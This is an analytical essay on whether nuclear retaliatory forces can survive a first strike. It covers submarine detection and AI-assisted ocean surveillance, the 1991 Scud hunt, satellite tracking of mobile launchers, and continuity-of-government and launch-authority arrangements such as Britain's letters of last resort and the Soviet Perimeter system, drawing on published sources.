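Quieting a submarine shrinks the area in which a microphone can detect it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites an estimate that China's first Type 094 submarines were about 100 times as loud as the quietest American and Russian ones. If this refers to sound power, and sound spreads evenly in all directions so that its intensity falls with the square of the distance, a microphone that could detect the Chinese submarine at 50 kilometers would detect the quieter one only at 5. It would then cover only a hundredth of the area.

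Builders spend heavily to remove small noises that could reveal a submarine's position. The Columbia class, which will replace the present American boats, will turn its propeller with an electric motor instead of mechanical gears. The first boat is about 17 months late, and its first patrol, planned for 2031, may also be delayed.

### A search area that grows by the hour

Suppose an aircraft detects a submarine and then loses it. At 5 knots, or 5 nautical miles an hour, the boat could be up to 120 nautical miles away after 24 hours, in any direction. The area in which it might be is

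π × 120² ≈ 45,000 square nautical miles

or about the size of England and Wales. Because this area grows with the square of the time, a sighting loses its value quickly. The last column below assumes, generously to the attacker, that one warhead would destroy any submarine within 3 nautical miles, and it ignores the overlap needed to leave no gaps.

| Time since last sighting | Farthest distance (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Warheads to cover it |
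|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.5 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 5 | 79 | 3 |
| 6 hours | 30 | 2,800 | 100 |
| 24 hours | 120 | 45,000 | 1,600 |
| 72 hours | 360 | 407,000 | 14,400 |

A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. If the attacker knows a submarine's position at launch, one warhead may be enough to destroy it. If the known position is a day old, the attacker would need nearly as many warheads as the United States has deployed.

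Searching the area again is slow. An underwater drone that moves at 5 knots and detects submarines within 5 nautical miles on either side covers 1,200 square nautical miles a day. Covering the area the boat could reach in 24 hours would take 38 such drones another day, and by then the boat could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Coasts and narrow straits limit where a boat can go, so navies try to detect submarines as they leave port or pass through a channel.

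### Every boat at the same moment

An attacker trying to disarm a submarine force has to locate every armed boat at the same time and destroy them all before any crew can fire. Finding one submarine is useful in an ordinary war but is not enough for this. Sinking the boats one at a time over several weeks would give the other side time to notice the losses and use the ones that remained.

If an attacker had a 90% chance of knowing the exact position of each of nine American submarines at sea at a chosen minute, and these chances were independent, the chance of locating all nine would be 0.9⁹, or 39%. On average, 0.9 of a submarine would escape, with about 80 warheads. For a 90% chance of locating all nine, the attacker would need a 98.8% chance for each, while 90% would be enough against Britain's single submarine at sea.

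Common-cause failure can affect either the submarines or the network tracking them. Boats of the same class contain the same pumps and turbines, so a navy that learned to recognize a faint tone from one might be able to find them all. A storm or a failed satellite link could make the tracking network lose several boats at once.

Loss (2019) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* that a leader who believes an enemy attack is coming anyway might accept worse odds and settle for a strike that is good enough.

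### How the Americans followed Soviet submarines

The United States once came much closer to being able to track Soviet missile submarines than the size of the ocean would suggest. From the 1950s, its navy laid lines of microphones on the seabed and connected them by cable to stations on shore. This Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS, picked up the steady low tones of Soviet machinery and propellers across great distances. It gave a submarine's rough position, which patrol aircraft narrowed down by dropping floating microphones. An American attack submarine could then move in behind the Soviet boat and follow it.

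Winter-Levy says that the U.S. Navy was "pretty good" at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. This was easier because Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and those in the north had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Early Soviet boats also carried missiles that could not reach most American targets from home waters, so they had to sail closer.

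In March 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* found a Soviet missile submarine in the Norwegian Sea, followed it for two days and lost it in a storm. A patrol aircraft from Iceland joined the search. *Batfish* regained contact between Iceland and the Faroe Islands and followed the boat for 44 days without a break.

This is good evidence that an enemy can track a missile submarine on patrol almost continuously while its crew believe they are hidden, but weaker evidence that the United States could have destroyed the whole Soviet submarine force at once. If each patrol in the 1980s lasted about 70 days, then 50 to 100 patrols a year would have kept 10 to 19 boats at sea on an average day. Following them all would have required at least as many attack submarines, with others ready to relieve them, and no gap in tracking like the one *Batfish* had during the storm. The Soviet Union also had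 hundreds of land-based missiles.

The American advantage in tracking Soviet submarines shrank. From the 1970s, Soviet boats carried missiles that could reach the United States from the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, so the boats no longer had to pass the microphones in the Atlantic. Newer Soviet submarines were also much quieter. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who sold secrets to the Soviet Union until 1985, probably helped its navy learn how easily the Americans could follow its boats.

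### Protected waters

Strategists call such a defended home sea a bastion. Warships, aircraft and attack submarines keep enemy forces out, but the missile submarines have less ocean to hide in. In the 1980s the U.S. Navy planned to send attack submarines into the Soviet bastions during a war, but that would have been a campaign of weeks rather than a single blow.

Russia still uses this arrangement. Army Recognition's *Russia deploys two thirds of its nuclear submarine force in Arctic* reports that seven missile submarines are based on the Kola Peninsula, less than a day from patrol areas in the Barents Sea. According to The Barents Observer's *Putin's favorite submarine returns to service, fueling Arctic nuclear buildup*, one of them, the *Karelia*, carries missiles with a range of up to 11,500 kilometers. It can therefore threaten the United States without leaving northern waters. Arctic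 ice also protects the submarines by keeping out ships and blocking the view from above. Submarines that leave these waters are easier to detect. In September 2025, Japan's navy spotted a modern Russian missile submarine in the La Pérouse Strait, north of Hokkaido.

A bastion involves a harder compromise for China. *The Maritime Leg of China’s Naval Deterrent is Coming of Age*, from the London defense institute RUSI, judges that China's present submarines are too noisy to pass reliably undetected through chokepoints such as the Bashi Channel, south of Taiwan. Ships and aircraft usually escort them in the South China Sea. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives their JL-3 missile a range of roughly 10,000 kilometers, which is too short to reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. The missile could reach the American Northwest from the Bohai Sea, in the north. But the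 Bohai covers only about 23,000 square nautical miles, half the area a submarine could reach within a day of being sighted, and much of it is too shallow to hide a large submarine.

A longer-range missile would ease this problem. On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile that flew 7,500 kilometers. RUSI thinks it may have flown unusually high, in which case its full range could be closer to 15,000 kilometers. Naval News' *China’s Pacific SLBM Test Signals Shift Toward Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* reported that analysts took the test as a sign that China wants to keep a boat at sea at all times. China is also developing a quieter submarine, the Type 096, but construction appears to be behind schedule.

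### Could the ocean become transparent?

Some analysts expect sensors to become so numerous, and computers so good at combining their data, that submarines will no longer hide successfully. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford a surveillance network larger than any yet attempted. Winter-Levy expects physics and countermeasures to keep the search for submarines uncertain, though he doesn't rule out periods when one side gains an advantage.

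The most direct way to extend the Cold War method would be to add more microphones. The world's oceans cover about 105 million square nautical miles. If each sensor could detect a submarine within 5 nautical miles, covering them all would take about 1.3 million sensors. If quieter boats cut that distance to half a nautical mile, it would take more than 130 million. A navy could avoid needing most of these sensors by watching only ports and straits, but the other side can most easily find and destroy sensors there. Winter-Levy adds that a defender can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys.

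Underwater drones could follow a submarine once another system had found it. Pimpale considers them the only way to track submarines consistently, and expects AI to overcome the present difficulty of operating them without human control. Their limited energy supply is a harder problem. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a battery that lasts four days at 5 knots lasts about 12 hours at 10. A nuclear submarine can outrun such a drone, though it makes more noise at high speed. The drones also have to report what they find, and covert underwater communication has a short range. In a bastion, the defender can hunt them with its own drones.

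In certain conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine at the surface. Pimpale proposes a large constellation that would search the oceans almost continuously, day and night and through cloud, and reports that the United States plans to launch its first satellite of this type in 2028. The wake depends heavily on the submarine's speed and depth. The main waves behind a vessel are about 68 meters long at 20 knots, but only about 4 meters at 5 knots. Waves reach down to only about half their length, so a boat moving slowly at a depth of 100 meters makes almost none at the surface. The boat can also disturb the boundary between layers of warmer and colder water, and traces of this may reach the surface, but natural underwater waves leave similar traces. A crew's best defense is to stay deep and slow, which also makes the boat quieter.

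Satellites could instead use lidar, which sends pulses of laser light into the water and measures the reflections. It could detect a stationary boat. Pimpale says it can reach 200 meters below the surface, which includes typical operating depths, but needs clear weather. If half the light is lost every 20 meters, a reasonable figure for clear open ocean, only about a millionth of it remains after the 400-meter round trip, before counting the light that the hull doesn't reflect. Going 100 meters deeper would weaken the signal by another factor of about 1,000, and a boat could also stay under cloud or in murky water.

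A steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance falls with the cube of the distance, so a detector 1,000 times as sensitive reaches only ten times as far. Conventional detectors on aircraft work at up to about a kilometer, so such an improvement might extend their range to 10 kilometers if changes in the Earth's own field did not hide the signal. Navies can weaken a hull's magnetism with electric coils or send the boat deeper.

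### What AI could add

Winter-Levy describes an AI system that combines sonar, magnetic readings, radar images, intercepted signals and reports from spies, and picks out patterns that human analysts would miss. The case for AI therefore does not depend on any one sensor being good enough alone. Averaging 100 readings with unrelated errors cuts the random error to a tenth. Averaging helps less if the same storm or passing tanker disturbs all the readings, and not at all if the submarine's trace never reached a sensor.

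Better analysis could make the largest difference by reducing false alarms. The oceans cover about a million squares of 100 square nautical miles each. If ten submarines were at sea, a system that recognized 99% of the squares with a submarine and wrongly flagged one empty square in 1,000 would produce about ten correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Covering every flagged square would take nearly 4,000 warheads, under the generous assumption used earlier. If AI reduced the false alarms to one in a million empty squares, about 40 warheads would be enough, and there would be a 90% chance that the system had flagged all ten submarines. Decoys would raise the number of false alarms again, and every alarm would have to be less than about an hour old.

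An attacker might also avoid having to search for the submarines by breaking into the systems a navy uses to track or communicate with them. A navy can limit what a break-in would reveal by giving each captain a large patrol area and letting the captain choose the route without reporting it.

In 2019 Loss judged that AI would only marginally improve the search for hidden nuclear weapons. Most of that analysis concerned mobile launchers on land and the image recognition of the time, so it is weak evidence about submarines today. In a newer paper, the researcher Tom Stefanick works through many of the likely measures and countermeasures at sea and concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for retaliation over the next 20 years and beyond.

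Navies are also investing in the expectation that their submarines will stay hidden. The United States expects to spend nearly $130 billion on the Columbia class and plans to keep Trident missiles in service until 2084. Its planners' expectation could be wrong, since the Soviet Union also invested heavily in submarines that the Americans were able to follow.

Pimpale's argument is strongest on timing. Russia has taken an average of eight years to build each of its newest missile submarines, so it could not respond to a sudden advance in detection by building a quieter class. It could much more quickly send more boats to sea, slow them down, deploy decoys and strengthen its bastions. The argument is weaker where it treats cost as the main obstacle, because cheaper satellites do not change how clear seawater is or how large a wake a slow boat leaves.

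A navy could settle much of the uncertainty about tracking submarines by testing its network against several of its own. The tests would have to cover different seas and seasons, with the operators not told where the submarines were and the crews using decoys and trying to escape. They would need to measure how often the network missed a boat, how many false alarms it raised, and how long it could follow all the boats at once. Detecting one submarine on a calm day would prove little. The public may never see the results, because a navy that could follow its rival's submarines would want the rival to keep believing they were hidden.

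## The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991

The closest land equivalent of a missile submarine is the mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile and can move between hiding places. Unlike a submarine, it needs roads and can't hide underwater. For six weeks in early 1991, the United States and its allies, who controlled the sky from the first day, tried to destroy Iraq's mobile launchers from the air while Iraqi crews were using them.

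Iraq's Scuds were an old Soviet missile that it had modified to fly farther with a smaller warhead. They were so inaccurate that Charles Horner, the American air commander, called the Scud "a lousy weapon," according to a U.S. Department of Defense account. Saddam Hussein fired them at Israel for political reasons, hoping that Israel would retaliate and that Arab states would then leave the coalition rather than fight beside Israel.

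### What the coalition knew

Before the war, American planners believed that Iraq had about 600 missiles, 28 fixed launchers and 36 mobile ones. These figures proved too low, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992). The planners had a better idea of where the missiles would come from, because analysts had worked out the modified Scud's range and drawn arcs 580 to 620 kilometers from its likely targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) reports that the launches matched these predictions.

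But the predicted areas were large, and nobody had identified the hiding places or launch points inside them. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found that much of the mobile force had probably left its bases by the end of August 1990, more than four months before the war. Analysts noticed vehicles disappearing a few at a time but couldn't see where they went, and the air planners did not recognize a general dispersal.

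The Air Force also had a warning that its crews might not find a launcher even if they knew where it was. In a trial called Touted Gleam in late 1990, crews searched at night for a real Scud launcher after receiving its precise coordinates. It proved "virtually impossible to find," especially when the missile was lying flat on the vehicle.

### Hiding, firing and leaving

On the first night of the war, the coalition bombed Iraq's fixed launch sites, hoping to eliminate most of the threat to Israel. Iraq never used those sites. They served as decoys while Iraq kept its mobile launchers elsewhere. Iraq fired the first Scuds at Israel at about 3 a.m. on January 18.

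A crew waited in a hiding place, drove to a launch point that Iraqi surveyors had already mapped, fired, and left within minutes. American planners had hoped for more time, because Soviet crews in exercises and Iraqi crews in the war with Iran had taken much longer to prepare to fire. The Iraqis sharply cut their preparation time and made more than 80% of their launches at night.

The Iraqis also avoided using the radio. Commanders appear to have sent all their orders by landline or courier, which may explain why the launches took place near major roads. Weather radars that worked with the launchers occasionally gave off signals, but American analysts could not match the signals to launches.

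Decoys made the search harder still. After the war, United Nations inspectors could not tell the best decoys from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards. The launch areas also contained tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked much like launchers on an aircraft's radar or infrared screen.

### The search from the air and on the ground

The coalition first concentrated on Iraq's air force and air defenses, and turned to the mobile launchers about four days into the war. A-10 attack planes searched the highways by day, and pairs of F-15E fighters circled near the launch areas at night, sometimes directed by one of two experimental E-8 radar aircraft. Satellites detected the heat of each launch. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* (1992) counts 2,493 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) against Scud targets.

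The U.S. Air Force survey counted about 1,460 strikes on Iraq's missile forces, but only about 215 were reported attacks on mobile launchers. Nearly half of the strikes hit fixed sites, or culverts and overpasses where launchers might be hiding, and some 30% hit factories and other supporting facilities. In about 1,000 other sorties, crews on patrol for Scuds bombed other targets.

Aircrews saw 42 launches themselves but seldom located the launcher well enough to attack it. Knowing its position to within a square mile generally did not help, because their sensors could not pick it out. A Pentagon science panel was more hopeful, giving an experienced F-15E crew a "pretty good chance" if they knew the launcher's position to within a kilometer or two. Israeli officials complained that the patrols were too cautious, and the aircraft did usually stay above 15,000 feet and circle near the launch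 areas rather than over them.

American and British commandos searched western Iraq on foot and in vehicles, and used lasers to guide bombs. According to one account, they found nine launchers under a bridge, and according to another, they exposed preparations for a final salvo of up to 29 missiles. William Rosenau's RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* judged that the terrain and Iraqi countermeasures had made the commandos' task extremely difficult.

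Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed another nine to eleven. The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Its detailed volume concludes that most of the objects hit, though not all, were decoys, ordinary vehicles or other things that resembled launchers. The U.S. Department of Defense account puts the number reported struck at 100 and says the survey found that most, and possibly all, were not real launchers. Pilots claimed more than twice as many launchers as Iraq was estimated to have before the war, and at least 19 survived it.

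### Fewer launches, but no confirmed kills

The hunt may still have protected Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iraq fired 88 Scuds in 43 days, with 33 in the first week (4.7 a day) and 55 in the remaining 36 days (1.5 a day). A declassified history released by the U.S. Department of Defense describes a fall from five launches a day in the first ten days to one a day afterward and credits the hunt.

This is suppression, which makes crews fire less often while the pressure lasts but doesn't destroy their launchers. A crew that expects aircraft overhead may stay hidden for another night or use a less suitable launch point. If the aircraft leave, it can go back to its old routine.

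The evidence that the hunt suppressed launches is fairly good but not conclusive. Iraq launched about 35% fewer missiles per week than it had against Iranian cities in 1988, when no comparable air attack threatened its crews. After the second week, launches from western Iraq, where the hunt was most intense, fell to four a week. Inspectors found evidence that Iraq still had at least 137 missiles at the end of the war, so it had not run out. But the Defense Intelligence Agency cautions that Iraq was fighting for different aims in 1991 and may have chosen a slower pace. Launches also recovered after a lull in the third and fourth weeks, and Iraq fired about as many missiles in the last eight days as in the second week.

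The same suppression would have achieved much less against missiles with nuclear warheads. Iraq would have fired ten missiles in about two days at the first week's rate, or in about a week at the later rate. The delay might have let people leave the cities or given aircraft more chances to find a launcher, but Iraq still fired 55 missiles after the first week. Stanley (2006), in *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment*, argues that if even one Scud had carried a weapon of mass destruction, nobody would remember the war as a coalition victory.

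Missile defense could not be relied on to stop the rest. The U.S. Army claimed in 1992 that its Patriot interceptors had succeeded against more than 70% of the Scuds they engaged over Saudi Arabia and more than 40% over Israel. It counted knocking a missile off course as a success, but a nuclear warhead knocked off course could still devastate a city. Steve Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service applied the Army's initial method and found only one destroyed warhead.

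### From finding a launcher to confirming its destruction

An attacker has to complete several steps in order, and a failure at any of them can save the launcher.

| Step | What the attacker must do | What happened in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect a possible launcher | Crews stayed in unknown hiding places, and the launch itself was often the first sign |
| Identify | Tell it from trucks and decoys | Aircraft sensors seldom could |
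| Track | Keep it in view until a weapon arrives | The launcher left within minutes |
| Strike | Hit it | Pilots reported about 215 strikes |
| Confirm | Learn what the weapon hit | Of about 80 claims by aircrews, the survey confirmed none |

An attacker with a 90% chance of success at each of the first four steps would have a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of destroying a given launcher. About seven of 20 launchers would survive. The last step destroys no launchers, but the attacker needs it to decide whether to continue. Planners who believed the pilots' reports in 1991 would have concluded that Iraq had no mobile launchers left.

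Tracking also makes identification easier. An attacker who keeps a launcher on camera from the moment it leaves its garage doesn't have to pick it out from other trucks later. If the attacker loses sight of it, they must identify it again, perhaps among decoys.

Even a short delay after a launch made the launcher harder to find. A Scud launcher could drive five miles in the ten minutes after firing, which put it anywhere in an area of 78 square miles. After half an hour at the same speed, the area would be about 700 square miles. By then the launcher might also have stopped under a bridge, where more aircraft overhead would not help find it.

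Nuclear weapons make the strike easier, because they can destroy a vehicle several kilometers from the explosion. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) calculated how many warheads the United States would need to destroy a Chinese DF-31 launcher if it knew the launcher's location at the moment of firing. Li assumed that American submarine missiles took 14 minutes to arrive and that a 100-kiloton warhead could destroy a launcher within 2.875 kilometers. At 40 kilometers an hour, the launcher could travel a little over nine kilometers in that time. Given China's average road density, it would take about eight warheads to cover every road the launcher might be on. If the launcher moved at 20 kilometers an hour, two would be enough.

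Li concluded that if the United States had located all of a force of about 20 such launchers, there would be no guarantee that any would survive. But if the last sighting was half an hour old when the American missiles took off, a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour could be 29 kilometers from where it was seen by the time they arrived. Covering the roads would then take about 80 warheads per launcher instead of eight. For 20 launchers, the total would rise from about 160 to 1,600, or nearly every warhead the United States has deployed.

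### Watching from orbit

Radar satellites seem well suited to closing such gaps because they can see at night and through cloud. Li examined an American plan for 21 of them, orbiting at about 1,000 kilometers. Each could watch a given place for about 13 minutes before the next one took over.

A launcher could escape the radar in several ways. The radar could not detect moving vehicles almost directly below it, and buildings, hills and trees would block its view from low angles. Li estimated that a satellite would have less than a one-in-four chance of seeing a launcher on a road beside ten-meter-high buildings, and almost no chance on a road lined with broad-crowned trees.

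The radar would detect a moving vehicle by a small change in the frequency of the reflected signal, which occurs only if the vehicle moves toward or away from the satellite. A truck crossing the line of sight at a right angle would disappear from the radar for roughly 36 to 100 seconds. If it turned at a busy junction during that time, the radar might be unable to distinguish it from other vehicles afterward.

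China could also build a box with flat, slightly tilted sides around the launcher to bounce most of the radar signal away from the satellite. Cutting the launcher's radar reflection to a fifth would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50. Cutting it to a fiftieth would raise the number to 200, and cutting it to the theoretical limit would raise the number to more than 2,100.

MacDonald's MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021), reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. MacDonald simulated different groups of radar satellites and the attacks they would support, and found that tracking mobile launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost on the order of a few hundred billion dollars. The tracking would still be vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or that defenders already had.

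The number of satellites is a smaller obstacle than it was. By 2025 the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, had launched more than 200 in about two years. Their sensors are secret, so the number doesn't show whether they can follow a launcher continuously. Commercial satellites photograph nearly all of the world's land about once a day, often enough to notice a new garage or an empty base but far too seldom to follow a truck. If AI cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth, as Pimpale expects by the mid-2030s, MacDonald's system might cost tens of billions of dollars, but trees and decoys would work just as well against it.

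Image-recognition software can help most with finding and identifying launchers. It can search far more pictures than human analysts could, and compare a vehicle's size and shape with known launchers. It has improved greatly since 2019, when Loss expected AI to add little to such searches. But a single picture may not reveal a good decoy. A long record of where each vehicle came from, who serviced it and which trucks traveled with it would be more useful.

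In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects that a combined search like the one Winter-Levy described for submarines will make launchers much easier to track on land. Drones, satellites, security cameras, mobile phones, hacked computers and informers would each occasionally detect a launcher, and AI would direct the next search. A box that defeats radar would not prevent the driver's phone from being tracked. This is a forecast, though, and a disarming strike would still require locating every launcher at once.

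### Was Iraq a fair test?

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, makes the fullest case that the Scud hunt is a misleading guide to nuclear forces. Long and Green point out that the coalition had not spent years studying how the Scud units moved. It was also using conventional bombs and taking few risks to stop an inaccurate missile that could not reach the United States. Large nuclear missiles are also harder to hide, and the Soviet SS-25 weighs more than twice as much as a Scud.

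They also describe a patient search. In 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent program to attack the Soviet Union's new mobile missiles. The United States used satellites to listen for radio messages between the launchers and their headquarters, and among the command, fuel and security vehicles that traveled with them. Over months, these could reveal which roads and launch points the crews used. The United States also began developing a stealthy drone to watch the missiles continuously, but canceled it after the Cold War ended. A later stealth drone, the RQ-170, has flown undetected over Iran and Pakistan, and small ground sensors can now report passing vehicles by satellite.

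Much of the evidence about results is still classified. Long and Green cite a Russian officer who wrote, relying on Western press reports, that intercepted signals had revealed the positions of Soviet rail-mobile missiles. According to an official American history, the program's goal was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the mobile force. Destroying 75% would still have left a quarter of the missiles. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

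The failure of the hunt in Iraq can't be applied directly to every mobile missile, partly because Iraq had months to disperse its launchers before the first bomb fell. Most nuclear launchers spend peacetime at known bases, which favors an attacker. Bracken notes that no country has ever sent its whole mobile missile force into the field, and that doing so in a crisis could provoke the attack it was meant to protect against.

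But later hunts have not always gone better. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) reports that mobile missiles were also hard to find in the 1999 Kosovo war, and air forces were again chasing launchers in Iran in 2025 and 2026. Long and Green rightly answer that such campaigns used restrained tactics and conventional weapons, but a nuclear attacker would need a far higher success rate.

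Iraq could tolerate the delays of sending orders by landline and courier because its missiles were not a nuclear deterrent. A nuclear crew that stays off the radio is hard to find, but an order to fire may take a long time to reach it. An attack on the capital could also cut the landline and kill the people who would have sent the courier. Leaders could authorize crews in advance to decide for themselves whether to fire, but a crew might then start a nuclear war by mistake.

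## Plans to keep governments working after a nuclear attack

Surviving missiles can deter an attack only if someone with authority can order their use and the order can reach the crews. Wohlstetter listed this among the requirements for a retaliatory force, but a whole arsenal may depend on the same few people and radio links to meet it. If crews can't fire without an order and there is a 40% chance that no order gets out, the chance of no retaliation is at least 40%, however many warheads survive. Continuity of government means the arrangements for passing on lawful authority and sending orders after an attack kills the leaders.

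### How few weapons it might take

The political scientist John Steinbruner argued in a 1981 article, *Nuclear Decapitation*, that 50 of the Soviet Union's thousands of nuclear weapons would probably be enough to stop the United States from directing its nuclear forces to any coherent purpose. He acknowledged that some bomber, submarine and missile crews might still retaliate on their own. Blair's 1985 book, *Strategic Command and Control*, went further, concluding that American command was too weak to direct effective retaliation and that this weakness invited a Soviet first strike.

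Officials had been reaching similar conclusions in secret. In *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*, Burr (2012) published an internal history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A Pentagon study group had found in 1971 that a small part of the Soviet arsenal could disable the worldwide American command system. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, concluded that a president who was in Washington when an attack began could command the forces until the bombs fell or try to escape, "but not both."

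Soviet leaders had the same fear. *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026), a study by a former Pentagon policy chief, notes that the American Pershing II missiles deployed in Europe in the 1980s could reach Moscow in eight minutes. According to *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), planners on both sides came to prefer striking first in a crisis because they doubted they could retaliate after an attack.

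The secret studies set a high standard, though. They mostly assessed whether a president could get a prompt, coordinated response from the forces after an attack, but an attacker has to consider whether any submarine captain will ever receive an order, or act without one. Burr also raises the possibility that American officials exaggerated the danger, since the U.S. Navy could hunt the Soviet submarines that threatened Washington from the Atlantic.

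### Successors and bunkers

The cheapest remedy is a list of successors. American law puts the vice president first, followed by the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet. Since 1980, one person on the list has stayed away whenever the rest gather, according to *The Finger on the Button*, a comparison of the nuclear-armed states by Lewis and Tertrais (2019). British prime ministers can secretly name up to three ministers as nuclear deputies. China has no known procedure, and Lewis and Tertrais expect that the sudden loss of its leader would set off a succession crisis. Few countries have had to use such a list because of an enemy attack, though Iran did after February 2026.

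A list of successors protects against the death of one leader, or of everyone in one room, but it helps less if the survivors disagree about who is in charge. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, published notes of a 1964 White House meeting. According to the notes, nuclear authority would pass from the vice president straight to the defense secretary, Robert McNamara. The vice presidency was vacant, and by law the speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency. After an attack, the speaker and McNamara might both have believed they were in command.

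Successors also need somewhere to work. In the 1950s the United States dug an alternate Pentagon into Raven Rock, a mountain in Pennsylvania, and a refuge for civilian officials into Mount Weather in Virginia. It also built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia. Such fixed sites protect against fallout and near misses, but Edelman says America's adversaries know where they are and would probably destroy them in any attempt at decapitation. The Greenbrier bunker relied mainly on secrecy, which it lost when The Washington Post described it in 1992. It was also several hours' drive from Washington, so it could have sheltered only people who left well before an attack.

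### Aircraft and radio links

An aircraft in flight is harder to target than a bunker. For nearly three decades, the Strategic Air Command kept a plane called Looking Glass in the air around the clock, ready to pass on an order to fire. Another command plane waited near Washington for the president. Blair writes that on warning of an attack, the plane would probably have taken off at once and met the president's helicopter outside the city, but the helicopter had to survive the trip.

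Blair served in the Looking Glass unit in the early 1970s and recalls that nobody had much confidence in it. A nuclear explosion high above the country would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can burn out electronics and might have brought the plane down. The Air Force's backup was six missiles in Missouri with radio transmitters that could broadcast the launch order in flight. But the missile crews relied heavily on an airborne command post to send them the order first, so a single pulse could have disabled both systems.

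Submarines are harder to reach, because only very low radio frequencies reach a useful depth in seawater. The shore stations that transmit them are large and easy to hit. The U.S. Navy therefore flies relay aircraft called TACAMO ("take charge and move out"), which trail wire antennas several miles long. The aircraft can replace lost shore stations, but only while they have fuel and somewhere to land. France has a last-resort network of trucks that would scatter across the country and raise antennas on balloons.

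A radio link can also fail by carrying a false order. According to Blair, Pentagon investigators found in the 1990s that hackers could take over the main transmitter for launch orders to American missile submarines in the Atlantic. The navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order.

### Authority given in advance

President Eisenhower authorized senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they had no time or no means to reach the president during a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. The authority lapsed as soon as contact was possible. Burr (2001) published the instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording because he worried that a commander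 might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation."

The arrangement protected against the loss of Washington because the commanders had separate headquarters. But Eisenhower wanted only six or seven of them to read the instructions, and the arrangement did not become public until the early 1980s, so it could not have deterred Soviet planners who did not know about it.

Until October 1968, the instructions also called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one of them had attacked, or if the attack was accidental or non-nuclear. President Johnson then approved a limited response against the country responsible, and a non-nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. His national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the old version "dangerous."

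Advance authority is also hard to take back. President Kennedy neither renewed nor revoked Eisenhower's letters, according to Blair. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers and long-range missiles, believed that he could order an attack if he lost contact with Kennedy. The public does not know whether any American commander has such authority today.

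### Britain's letters of last resort

Each British prime minister writes four letters, one for each missile submarine, and the navy locks them in safes on board. A captain opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) lists four possible instructions, attributed to the historian Peter Hennessy's account: join the Americans, sail to Australia, destroy the attacker's capital, or use your own judgment. In other accounts, the prime minister can also forbid retaliation.

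The letters protect against the loss of every leader and every transmitter. Their weakness is that the captain must judge what has happened without sending a message, because doing so could reveal the submarine. One of the last tests is to check over several days whether BBC Radio 4's morning news program is still on the air. A long power failure could also silence it, so the captain needs other signs.

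A letter can also be out of date. Naval Gazing (2026) recounts that a submarine which sailed shortly before Tony Blair replaced John Major in 1997 carried Major's instructions. Some letters may have ordered no retaliation, but the Soviet Union had no way of knowing their contents. The American Prospect's *Human Button* (2008) reports that Denis Healey, a former defense secretary, would not have retaliated even if the Soviet Union had destroyed Britain, while James Callaghan, a former prime minister, would have.

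### Perimeter

Soviet leaders did not want generals deciding for themselves, so they built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff activates a radio bunker by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Instruments at the bunker detect nuclear explosions nearby and a break in contact with the General Staff.
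3. The bunker transmits a launch order to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. The rockets take off and broadcast the order to the nuclear missiles below during a 30-minute flight.

In a test in November 1984, one of these rockets relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then took off.

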